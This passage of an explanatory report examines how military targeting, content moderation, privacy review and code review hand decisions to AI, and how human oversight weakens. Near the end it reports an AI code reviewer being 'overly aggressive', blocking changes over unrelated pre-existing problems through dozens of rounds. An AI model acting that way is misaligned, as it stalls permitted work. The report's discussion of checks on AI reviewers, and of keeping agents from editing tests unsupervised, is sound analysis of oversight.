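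To determine how far this happened at Minab, investigators would need to know whether Maven proposed the site or planners took it from an older list, and how many other targets carried the same warning. If nearly all did, commanders may have learned to disregard it.

### Human judgment and the approval button

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve some new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but others are exempt, including some defensive systems that operators supervise.

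The word "appropriate" allows both of Patriot's modes. That flexibility has a purpose, since requiring approval for each launch could leave a base defenceless against a large missile attack. But it also means the directive sets no minimum decision time and no error rate. Because the directive governs weapons, it does not determine how closely an analyst must examine a building that decision-support software suggests as a target.

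Meanwhile, Pentagon policy has pushed for more speed. The Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among the desired results. Its January 2026 AI strategy goes further and calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around current AI capabilities (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An accompanying effort to open up military data could help prevent another Minab, since reviewers might have seen the 2019 note if it had been in the target database. CSET notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January gave the Pentagon's AI office authority to make such data available.

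At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said of human oversight that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She also questioned whether someone supervising several systems could notice a wrong recommendation in time to intervene.

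Admiral Cooper had given the military's answer in March, when he wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could reduce work that used to take hours or days to seconds. His statement answers the charge that machines choose whom to kill, but not Mysyshyn's objection. She accepted that people press the button but disputed that this proves they have real authority, beyond the formal authority Cooper described.

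The military's stronger argument is that if software takes over searching, copying and routing, people could spend the saved time on judgment. A CSET study of other uses for such tools, including ammunition supply and the planning of daily air missions, argues that they could speed up work while preserving its quality and human judgment. In targeting, this depends on whether commanders use the saved time to examine each target for longer or to strike more targets. In the first days of the Iran war they struck more targets, and Feldstein describes the time for reviewing each one as "exceedingly small".

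Reviews after a strike could show whether that pace causes more mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends more on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than on whether a person or a machine made the decision. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic lawmakers Crow and Warren and their colleagues report that the department's inspector general now rates all 11 of the plan's objectives "at risk" because the department stopped making progress on them.

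## How have online platforms replaced human moderators and risk reviewers?

Unlike an air defence crew, an online platform can undo most of its mistakes, so reviewing decisions afterwards is more useful. If software wrongly deletes a video, the platform can restore it, though the audience may have moved on by then. Platforms also have little alternative, because they handle so much content. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta, which owns both platforms, has also automated much of the less visible work of deciding whether new product features are safe enough to launch.

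### How software sorts posts

A moderation system typically starts with a classifier, software that scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. The platform sets two thresholds for these scores. The software deletes posts above the removal threshold without human review. Posts below the lower risk threshold stay up unless a user reports them. Human moderators review posts that score between the two. Users whose posts are removed can usually appeal.

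Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day, and 2,500 of them break its rules.

| Classifier score | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 80–94 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 50–79 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Below 50 | 95,000 | 250 |

The platform can divide this work between software and people in several ways. In this simplified example, moderators are always right and users report nothing.

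| Setting | Posts people check | Harmless posts removed | Rule-breaking posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes 95 and above; people check 50–94 | 4,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Software removes 80 and above; people check 50–79 | 3,000 | 350 | 250 |
| Software removes 95 and above; people check 80–94 | 1,000 | 50 | 850 |
| Software removes 50 and above; nobody checks | 0 | 2,750 | 250 |
| Software removes 95 and above; nobody checks | 0 | 50 | 1,550 |

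Lowering the removal threshold from 95 to 80 saves 1,000 human checks a day and deletes 300 more harmless posts. Raising the risk threshold from 50 to 80 saves 3,000 checks and leaves 600 more rule-breaking posts up. The classifier is equally accurate in every row. A platform without moderators can use the thresholds to choose who bears the errors but not to avoid them.

Appeals pass some of the checking on to users. If the software removes every post that scores 50 or more, and one in ten people with a harmless post appeals successfully, the platform restores 275 harmless posts and leaves the other 2,475 down. The platform also learns nothing from appeals about rule-breaking posts that the software missed.

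### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flagged videos and sent them to human reviewers, who cleared millions of them in an ordinary quarter. In early 2020, YouTube let its reviewers stay at home because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which greatly reduced the number of videos they could check.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. The company could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. It could also let software remove many videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some broke no rules. YouTube chose the second option and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

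From April to June 2020, the first full quarter under this arrangement, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than double the number in the previous quarter, according to the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020). Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the figures for appeals.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
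|---|---|---|
| Appeals against removals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Removals and appeals on YouTube both roughly doubled, so uploaders still appealed a little under 3% of removals, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. If YouTube had monitored only the appeal rate, it would have noticed almost no change in quality.

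The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, but the software's error rate was probably higher, since most uploaders never appealed. It was probably also well below 50%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules.

YouTube generally stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count against a channel) for videos that software had removed without human review, unless it was very confident in the decision. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. In terms of the cost rule, YouTube let the error rate p rise and tried to reduce L, the loss from each error.

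The episode is an imperfect natural experiment. YouTube broadened its criteria for removal at the same time as it lost reviewers, so the extra mistakes reflect both changes. The first quarter may also have had unusually few removals. The increase was only 27% when compared with the second quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 9 million videos. YouTube also changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Still, the doubling of the appeal success rate is hard to explain unless removals had become less accurate.

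In August YouTube said it was assigning returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most impact. It set no date for restoring the old arrangement everywhere. It acknowledged that its software depends on reviewers' decisions for the training data and feedback that improve its accuracy. A platform that cuts human review to save money therefore also reduces its supply of corrected examples.

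During the same shortage, Instagram notified users that it might not consider their appeals, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Instagram removed more than 380,000 posts for alleged terrorist content in the second quarter of 2020, somewhat fewer than the 440,000 in the first, but appeals against those removals fell from about 8,100 to zero. YouTube's appeals had at least exposed a problem, whereas Instagram lost this way of correcting mistaken removals and measuring how common they were.

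### Meta's filters and moderators

In January 2025 Meta reduced its software's authority. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the automatic filters would focus on illegal content and serious violations, and would need much higher confidence before removing anything. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user's report, according to his statement in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025). This resembles a move from the fourth row of the example towards the fifth, with users doing part of the searching.

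Meta soon reported half as many moderation mistakes, while violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook (Engadget, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*). Meta attributed a rise in violent and graphic content to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit the increase (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025).

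The size of the trade-off is uncertain because Meta changed some of its rules at the same time. The Beirut-based digital rights organisation SMEX (2025) argues that the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms, since the changes affect how Meta assesses and reports violations such as hate speech. If a platform stops prohibiting a kind of post, its counts of violations and wrong removals can both fall even if moderation hasn't improved.

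Over the following year, Meta turned to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use them to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these contractors have included staff of the consulting firm Accenture. Meta argued that software suits repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, including those about appeals of disabled accounts and reports to the police.

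In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But scams and impersonation often involve a fact that software can check, such as whether an account belongs to a celebrity. Success with these is weaker evidence that the systems can handle satire or slang, which sometimes confused Meta's earlier tools, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

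Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a form of staged delegation. The company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and moves to "AI-first enforcement" only when the model has consistently outperformed the existing systems in every test. It then keeps monitoring the model's accuracy. Meta gives no accuracy benchmarks or sample sizes, so outsiders can't judge how much evidence it requires before making the switch.

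In March Meta said the transition would take "the next few years". By June language models had already replaced half of human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised by heise online, and Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. The report's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for the company's huge investments in AI. Meta denied this and cited the models' quality. In its internal tests, they made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

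Some employees thought Meta was moving too fast and had too few measures of performance, which Meta disputed. Employees had also been told to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. The switch would require new tests even where Gemini had done well.

By November the complaints were more specific. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays a Guardian report in which staff described "skeleton teams", some half their former size. They said the AI systems often removed acceptable posts and had particular difficulty with nuance in languages other than English. Users also found it harder to get these mistakes corrected. Meta cited the same test averages in reply and noted that people can appeal.

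Both accounts could be true. Suppose human moderators make 100 errors, 90 in widely spoken languages and 10 in less common ones. If AI cuts the first group to 72 but raises the second to 15, the total falls by 13%, to 87, but speakers of the less common languages face 50% more errors. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. Settling the matter would require results for each language.

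### What the published error rates measure

In late 2025, Meta began publishing its global "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. For the third quarter it reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content, which could still mean up to 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion pieces of content.

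Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures don't support the claim that moderation collapsed as AI took over more of it, at least up to June. But they combine removals by people and software, and they aren't broken down by language. They also can't confirm or refute what employees described in November.

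To measure violations that stay up, which precision doesn't count, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules. It credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

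Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If that AI misses the same violations as the model that removes posts, the measured prevalence will be too low. Changes in human labeling can also affect the figures. The same report attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how Meta trained its reviewers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, so a large platform can't leave appeals entirely to software.

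An error rate under the Act is only informative if readers know how the platform calculated it. YouTube's reinstatements in 2020, for example, were 1.4% of removals and 50% of appeals. Experts would get a better estimate by judging a random sample of automated decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, without seeing what the software did.

The public can also learn of moderation errors months after they happen. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's wrong removals for what the company called a very brief period, and Meta disclosed this in the report it published the following March. Meta moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports in 2026, partly to align with the EU's reporting schedule.

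### TikTok's cuts in London

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, announced in August 2025 that it would make 400 staff in London redundant, The Independent reported. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, wrote to MPs in October that every redundancy was in the trust and safety team and that the cuts would effectively end content moderation in London (TUC, 2025). The unions said TikTok was replacing people with "unproven AI" and had no business case for it, given its strong finances. They also accused it of union-busting, because the redundancies came days before staff were due to vote on union recognition (Workplace Journal, *TUC urges TikTok to come clean as MPs investigate AI-driven job cuts*, 2025).

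The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the complaint. It asked whether TikTok had assessed the risk to users and gave it until 10 November to respond. The request was sensible because a risk assessment made before the cuts would show what evidence TikTok had wanted before giving up human review. One written afterwards would be weaker evidence, since TikTok would already have had a decision to defend.

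The loss of moderators in one city doesn't prove that software took over their work. A year earlier, TikTok had planned cuts in Britain and Malaysia, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) linked to a wider reduction of in-house teams. The Bureau also reported that some moderators working for a TikTok contractor in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 for moderators in Britain. A platform could therefore save money by moving the work abroad, even if its software hadn't improved. Distinguishing automation from relocation would require knowing how many decisions people made across all locations before and after the cuts.

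### Who approves Meta's new features

A change to a recommendation algorithm can affect billions of people at once, while removing a post affects mainly its author and audience. Meta's staff therefore used to assess the risks of new features before launch, including whether a feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false information.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy assessments.

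| | Earlier process | Process in the 2025 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff reviewers | In most cases an AI system, which gives an instant decision based on a questionnaire |
| What has to happen before launch | Reviewers approve the feature | The product team confirms that it has met the system's requirements |
| When staff reviewers examine a project | By default | In some cases, such as new risks or a request from the product team |

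The reviewers lost their veto in most cases, and the product teams gained much of that authority. NPR reports that the teams would decide whether a project needed manual review. The people who want to launch a feature therefore help decide whether anyone else examines it, whereas in content moderation, doubtful posts go to a person based on a score.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. The loan officers who distorted applications when their pay depended on volume had a similar incentive. An AI system can apply every rule correctly and still approve a harmful feature if the questionnaire omits the feature's main risk.

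Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents suggested a broader scope, since Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, saw a case for automation to reduce duplicated work, as long as people kept a check on the systems.

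The number of reviews supports her argument. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports that the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If software handled 90% of them, people would have 180 left to examine and, with the same staff, could spend ten times as long on each. But in October 2025 Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its risk and privacy teams, which could reduce that time.

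Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, wrote in an internal memo that a more automated process had made some roles unnecessary. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions that the published parts of the memo refer to automation in general, not specifically to AI. The affected teams appear to have handled compliance with Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The settlement cost Meta $5 billion and still requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039.

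Meta has given differing accounts of what the software does. In June 2025 its privacy policy official Rob Sherman wrote that an internal tool flagged legal and policy requirements but took no part in risk decisions, according to CPO Magazine. The documents NPR obtained described an "instant decision". The two accounts may concern different tools. If they concern the same one, the dispute resembles the SCHUFA case, in which a credit agency argued that it only supplied a score. The important question is whether anyone outside the product team reviews the result before launch and can block the launch.

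Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes a programme at Meta with AI "at its core" and manual processes as "the fallback". In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. Meta's tools also scan product plans and code during development, which could catch problems earlier than the old review did. Protti reports better outcomes but doesn't give an error rate or say whether experts check every automated assessment or only a sample.

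For new kinds of products, senior experts make the important decisions, and Meta turns those decisions into requirements that the system can reuse. As with preset trading limits, people exercise their judgment in advance and software applies it. But comparing an order's size with a limit is easy, while it is much harder to tell whether a new feature for teenagers raises the same risks as the one the experts wrote the rule for.

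Meta also gets less feedback on these decisions than on its moderation. Users can see that a post of theirs was deleted and appeal within minutes, but they may never learn that a feature exposed their data, or that a reviewer would have objected to it. Meta said in an internal announcement quoted by NPR that its Irish headquarters would keep making decisions about products and user data in the EU. If staff there still review features that the automated process has approved elsewhere, their objections could show what that process misses.

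## How do software companies let code through without a human reviewer?

Faulty code often fails within hours and engineers can usually undo it, whereas a risky product feature can do harm for years before anyone notices. Software companies therefore get better feedback than most organisations when they loosen a check, in this case code review. Traditionally, a colleague reads each proposed code change, also known as a pull request or diff, and approves it before the author can merge it into the shared code, or "land" it.

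Some companies now let AI review some of their code changes in place of a colleague. One large codebase at Vercel, a web hosting company, receives over 400 changes a week, and until recently a person had to approve each one. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that an AI agent now reviews and merges 58% of them without a human reviewer. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Intercom, a customer service software company, reports a lower share in *AI is approving our pull requests*, just over 19% for its two main codebases.

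### Why volume strains code review

Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, lists five classical purposes of code review: finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, checking security, spreading knowledge and keeping teammates aware of each other's work. Teams used to achieve the last two with almost no extra effort. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Review therefore kept pace, and people learned how the system fitted together by reading each other's changes.

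AI agents now write code much faster than anyone can read it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a careful review took ten minutes, reviewing every change would have occupied about 52 people full time in May and 625 in September. The software that stores and combines the changes could not keep up either, so Anthropic replaced it with its own system.

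Code output has grown similarly at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a year the average human-written change doubled in length, and developers submitted 51% more changes. These figures imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Authority can shift under this pressure before anyone changes a rule. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* relays customers' complaints that developers are stretched thin and skim many changes. A reviewer who skims keeps formal authority over the change, but real authority passes to whoever wrote it, increasingly an AI agent.

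Some maintainers have responded by reading fewer changes. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine that received ten or more changes in a day from some contributors. The project now limits how many changes each person can have open. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says he intends to concentrate on contributors who use the software. A company can't ignore its own engineers like this. It can add people to the process, as Amazon did with an extra sign-off, but that takes more reviewing time, which is already short.

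### Meta's RADAR, step by step

Meta's answer is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves some changes without a person and sends the rest to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues describe a series of filters:

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change, which determines the rules that apply.
2. It excludes some areas altogether, including open-source code, code that falls under a US law on financial reporting, and code that requires additional reviews.
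3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. RADAR uses percentiles as thresholds, so P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest estimated risk.
4. A large language model reads the code. It can accept the change only if every edit fits a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding a test, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a possible security flaw, sends the change to a person.
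5. Automated tests and other fixed checks have to succeed.
6. If software wrote the change, it lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

For the last group, Meta has flipped the default, so a person has only a veto until the delay runs out.

If an employee's change passes the filters, its author can land it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR waives that later review too if the change meets stricter criteria. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

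The rules vary a good deal depending on where a code change comes from. At Meta, many of the AI-written changes come from RACER, an agent that makes routine edits by following written instructions called runbooks.

| Source of the change | What RADAR examines | Usual risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Program that makes the same edit by fixed rules | Nothing in the individual change; people approved the program beforehand | None |
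| AI-generated bulk edits | Risk score and AI review of each change | P20 |
| RACER runbook | The same, plus the runbook's track record and a daily cap | P20, or P50 for proven runbooks |
| Employee | Author's role and experience, risk score, AI review | P5 |

The first row resembles the preset limits in trading. Approving the program once is enough because a fixed rule makes the same kind of edit every time. An AI model may write something different in each file, so approving its instructions doesn't ensure that each change is correct.

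RADAR is also stricter with employees than with proven runbooks. A likely reason is that a runbook builds up a record by doing one narrow task thousands of times, while an engineer's work can range from fixing a typo to redesigning a payment system.

### How a runbook earns more authority

RADAR delegates authority to each runbook in stages. To land changes without a human reviewer, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. It also needs low rates of reverts and of rejections by human reviewers, and a minimum number of landed changes. Runbooks with a strong safety record can qualify for the P50 threshold and a higher daily cap. Daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes.

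An automated system's authority can also shrink. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents, and excludes those with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that an agent doesn't change the company's tests unsupervised. If two runbooks make identical edits, RADAR can block the one with a history of reverts and let the other continue. As in Dodge's sampling plan, human review returns after bad results without a new policy decision.

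Sixty clean days provide more evidence about a runbook that lands many changes than about one that lands few. A runbook that lands ten changes a day lands 600 in that time. If none caused an incident, the 3/n bound puts its incident rate below 0.5%. At the highest cap of 2,000 changes a day, a rate of 0.5% would mean ten incidents a day. The true rate is probably far lower, but 600 changes are too few to show that. Meta could address this by raising caps gradually, so that each increase rests on a larger record than the last.

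The rejection rate also becomes less informative after promotion. When people review every change, their rejections reveal errors before they reach users. Once most changes land without review, a low rejection rate may only mean that few people looked. Whether the runbook keeps its authority then depends mainly on reverts and incidents, which appear after the harm has started.

Organisations within Meta can set their own risk-score thresholds. One effectively skips the score for software-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer. This removes a layer of protection, since the score and the reviewer use different methods and may catch different errors.

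Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which doubled the share of changes that could pass this filter. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the move did not reduce safety, but they report only combined safety results for all of RADAR's changes. Testing their conclusion would require a separate incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the old threshold would have kept out. If those changes caused more incidents, the safer changes could hide the increase in the combined results.

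### What RADAR's results prove

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the landed changes were reverted, or undone after being accepted, a third as often as other changes, and that their rate of production incidents was a fiftieth as high.

Meta selects low-risk changes for RADAR, so these ratios don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 1,000 out of a million changes cause incidents, the 100,000 flagged changes include 600 of them, a rate of 0.6%, and the other 900,000 include 400, a rate of 0.044%. In this example, selection alone makes the unflagged changes over 13 times as safe as the flagged ones.

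RADAR also leaves out sensitive areas and favours simple edits, which should widen the gap. Selection could therefore explain most or even all of the difference in incidents. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

A footnote in their paper gives more relevant evidence. Experts examined every incident that followed a RADAR review, and the wording suggests they judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. In the cost rule, the detection rate d for these incidents would then be close to zero, so human review would have prevented almost no loss. This is a good argument for dropping human review of such changes. But the experts worked for the company that built RADAR, and they judged only incidents, not reverts or the slower damage from code that is hard to maintain.

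Meta could settle much of the question by sending a random 2% of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers, without revealing that RADAR had approved them, and counting the serious errors they find. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day. At a 60% approval rate, the sample from such a day would be about 300 changes.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would be a reduction of 77%, or that those changes took 3.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 70%. They also report a 35% cut in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review. Selection affects both comparisons, since simple changes would probably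 close faster under any reviewer.

### The Claude Code team

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. Wang and colleagues, who describe the Claude Code team's review process, think asking whether a person read the code is a poor way to judge safety. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check is most likely to catch it.

Before a person sees a code change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the code without access to the first agent's working context. Once the author submits the change, several agents search for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate AI review checks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

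At Anthropic, a classifier decides whether a code change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. After a new feature is merged, employees use it first, and the team can switch it off quickly if it malfunctions.

The team aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, who can be the change's author. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each change needs and how long the change waits for a person. It also checks that reverts and incidents don't rise, reasoning that people would then spend the time saved on reviews making repairs.

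Letting the author count as the one human who checks a change makes a big difference, because authors usually want their changes to go out, as Meta's product teams do when they answer a risk questionnaire. Most mammograms in the MASAI trial also had only one reader, but that radiologist had no stake in clearing a scan. When Claude has written the code, the author may at least read it as someone else's work. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that when a separate person reviews a change at Anthropic, they usually skim it for design problems and assume that the code works.

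Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. The number of reverted changes may still have risen. For example, a team that went from reverting 5% of 1,000 changes to reverting 3% of 2,000 would go from 50 reverts to 60.

The falling revert rate is encouraging because it compares the same team before and after, rather than easy changes with hard ones. Still, the models, the tests and the kinds of code changes may all have shifted over those months. The team can also deal with a fault by switching off a feature or merging a correction, and if it has come to prefer these remedies, its revert rate will fall even if its error rate doesn't.

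The company Imprint also reports gains in both speed and quality. According to *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026), its average engineer merges four times as many changes as two years earlier, and the total number of incidents fell by 42% from one half-year to the next. The two figures cover different periods and can't show what caused the improvement.

Using Claude as both writer and reviewer creates another risk. A reviewer that starts without the writer's working context is less likely to repeat its reasoning, but similar models may still miss the same errors, in which case the second check adds little. Occasional reviews by people or another company's model would help the team measure how often this happens.

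Vaughan (2026), in *The 80% Threshold*, reports that Anthropic looked back at production incidents and found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. His conclusion that the other two-thirds needed human judgment doesn't follow, because any people who reviewed those bugs before they reached production had missed them too. The finding supports adding AI review to human review. To justify replacing human review, Anthropic would also need to count the bugs that people caught and the AI would have missed.

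### Code that no one fully understands

Wang and colleagues write that review serves two purposes, finding problems and building a shared understanding of the code. Automation has helped much more with finding problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind, and reports that practitioners are testing whether this is workable.

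The claim is less radical than it sounds, since no one at a large company ever understood all of its software. But somebody needs to understand each part well enough to repair it quickly. Knight Capital's technicians didn't know that an old function was still active on one server, and they activated it on seven more while trying to fix the router. Tests can show that code works, but they don't ensure that anyone could diagnose a later failure.

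Edward Yang, who works on the widely used open-source AI library PyTorch, argues in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025) that review is partly a way for teammates to agree on how their software should work. On this view, a tool that caught every bug still wouldn't replace a colleague, because the colleague also learns what changed and why.

The computer scientist Martin Monperrus disagrees. According to Vaughan's account in *The End of Code Review*, he argues that agents can serve all five goals of review at lower cost, and that requiring people to review AI-written code is a dead end because they can't reliably catch its subtle errors. He has a good case on defects, where companies can measure whether people or agents find more. His argument is weaker on shared knowledge. An agent can explain any piece of code on request, but an engineer has to know enough to ask the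 right question, and engineers used to get some of that knowledge by regularly reading code.

The loss of shared knowledge also depends on which changes people stop reading. Adams and colleagues studied how review spreads knowledge at Meta and judged the trade-off favourable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people typically review. Few engineers learn much from reviewing an agent's deletion of unused code, for example. Adams and colleagues warn that the trade-off may become less favourable as automation takes on more kinds of changes.

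AI reviewers can also create work. InfoQ reports that one Claude Code change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Yang had a similar problem at PyTorch. He writes in *AI Agents* (2026) that Claude was "overly aggressive as a code reviewer", so he wrote down when a problem should hold up a change. One of his rules is to fix existing problems separately. By writing the standard, Yang kept the authority to decide which problems are serious enough to block a change.

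### GreenLight at PyTorch

PyTorch handed authority to AI in smaller steps than Meta did. In early May 2026, Yang introduced a tool that began work only after a person had approved a change. It starts the automated tests, works out whether any failures are real, and fixes simple ones (Yang, 2026, *mergedog*). A person then gives the command to merge.

Later that month, *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026* (Yang, 2026) announced plans for an open-source version of RADAR. It would approve changes only from maintainers who could already approve edits to the affected files. Yang wrote that the aim was to speed up changes that were already easy to review, not to lower PyTorch's standard.

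The plan has since become GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that an AI reviewer can now approve maintainers' changes. In effect, PyTorch no longer requires a second person to read changes written by people it already trusts. Changes from anyone else still need a human reviewer, however safe they look. This requirement protects the project against a malicious contributor who learns which changes the AI accepts, but not against one who takes over a maintainer's account.

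The playbook also required maintainers to read every line of AI-generated code used in place of their own, and it barred unreviewed AI code from the main repository. GreenLight is consistent with this only if maintainers read what their agents write, which the AI reviewer can't easily check.

Yang suggests that people could review a verifier, a program that checks other code's output, instead of reviewing that code. PyTorch would consider accepting unreviewed code if it came with a verifier that people had reviewed. This could save a lot of reading where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a program that sorts a list may be long and intricate, but a short one can confirm that the result is in order and that no items are missing.

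### OpenAI's blocking reviewer

Every code change by an OpenAI engineer now goes through an AI security review that can block the merge without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarises an article in The New Stack.

An AI that can only block code changes is safer to introduce than one that can approve them. An engineer loses time if the AI wrongly blocks a change, but a wrong approval can put a security flaw into the product. The power to block changes is still part of decision authority, so OpenAI has transferred some of that authority to the AI. How much depends on who can overrule it. If any engineer can dismiss a finding, the AI can only advise and delay. A false alarm could hold up an urgent repair if nobody can dismiss it quickly.

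An AI reviewer that can block changes can also weaken the human check beside it. Engineers who know that an AI looks for security flaws may stop looking for them, and may assume that a change is safe if the AI doesn't block it. OpenAI's review models score as "superhuman" on its correctness and security benchmarks, which makes this reliance more reasonable. But a benchmark doesn't measure how many real flaws get past the reviewer at OpenAI, so the company would still need to plant flaws and count how many the reviewer catches.

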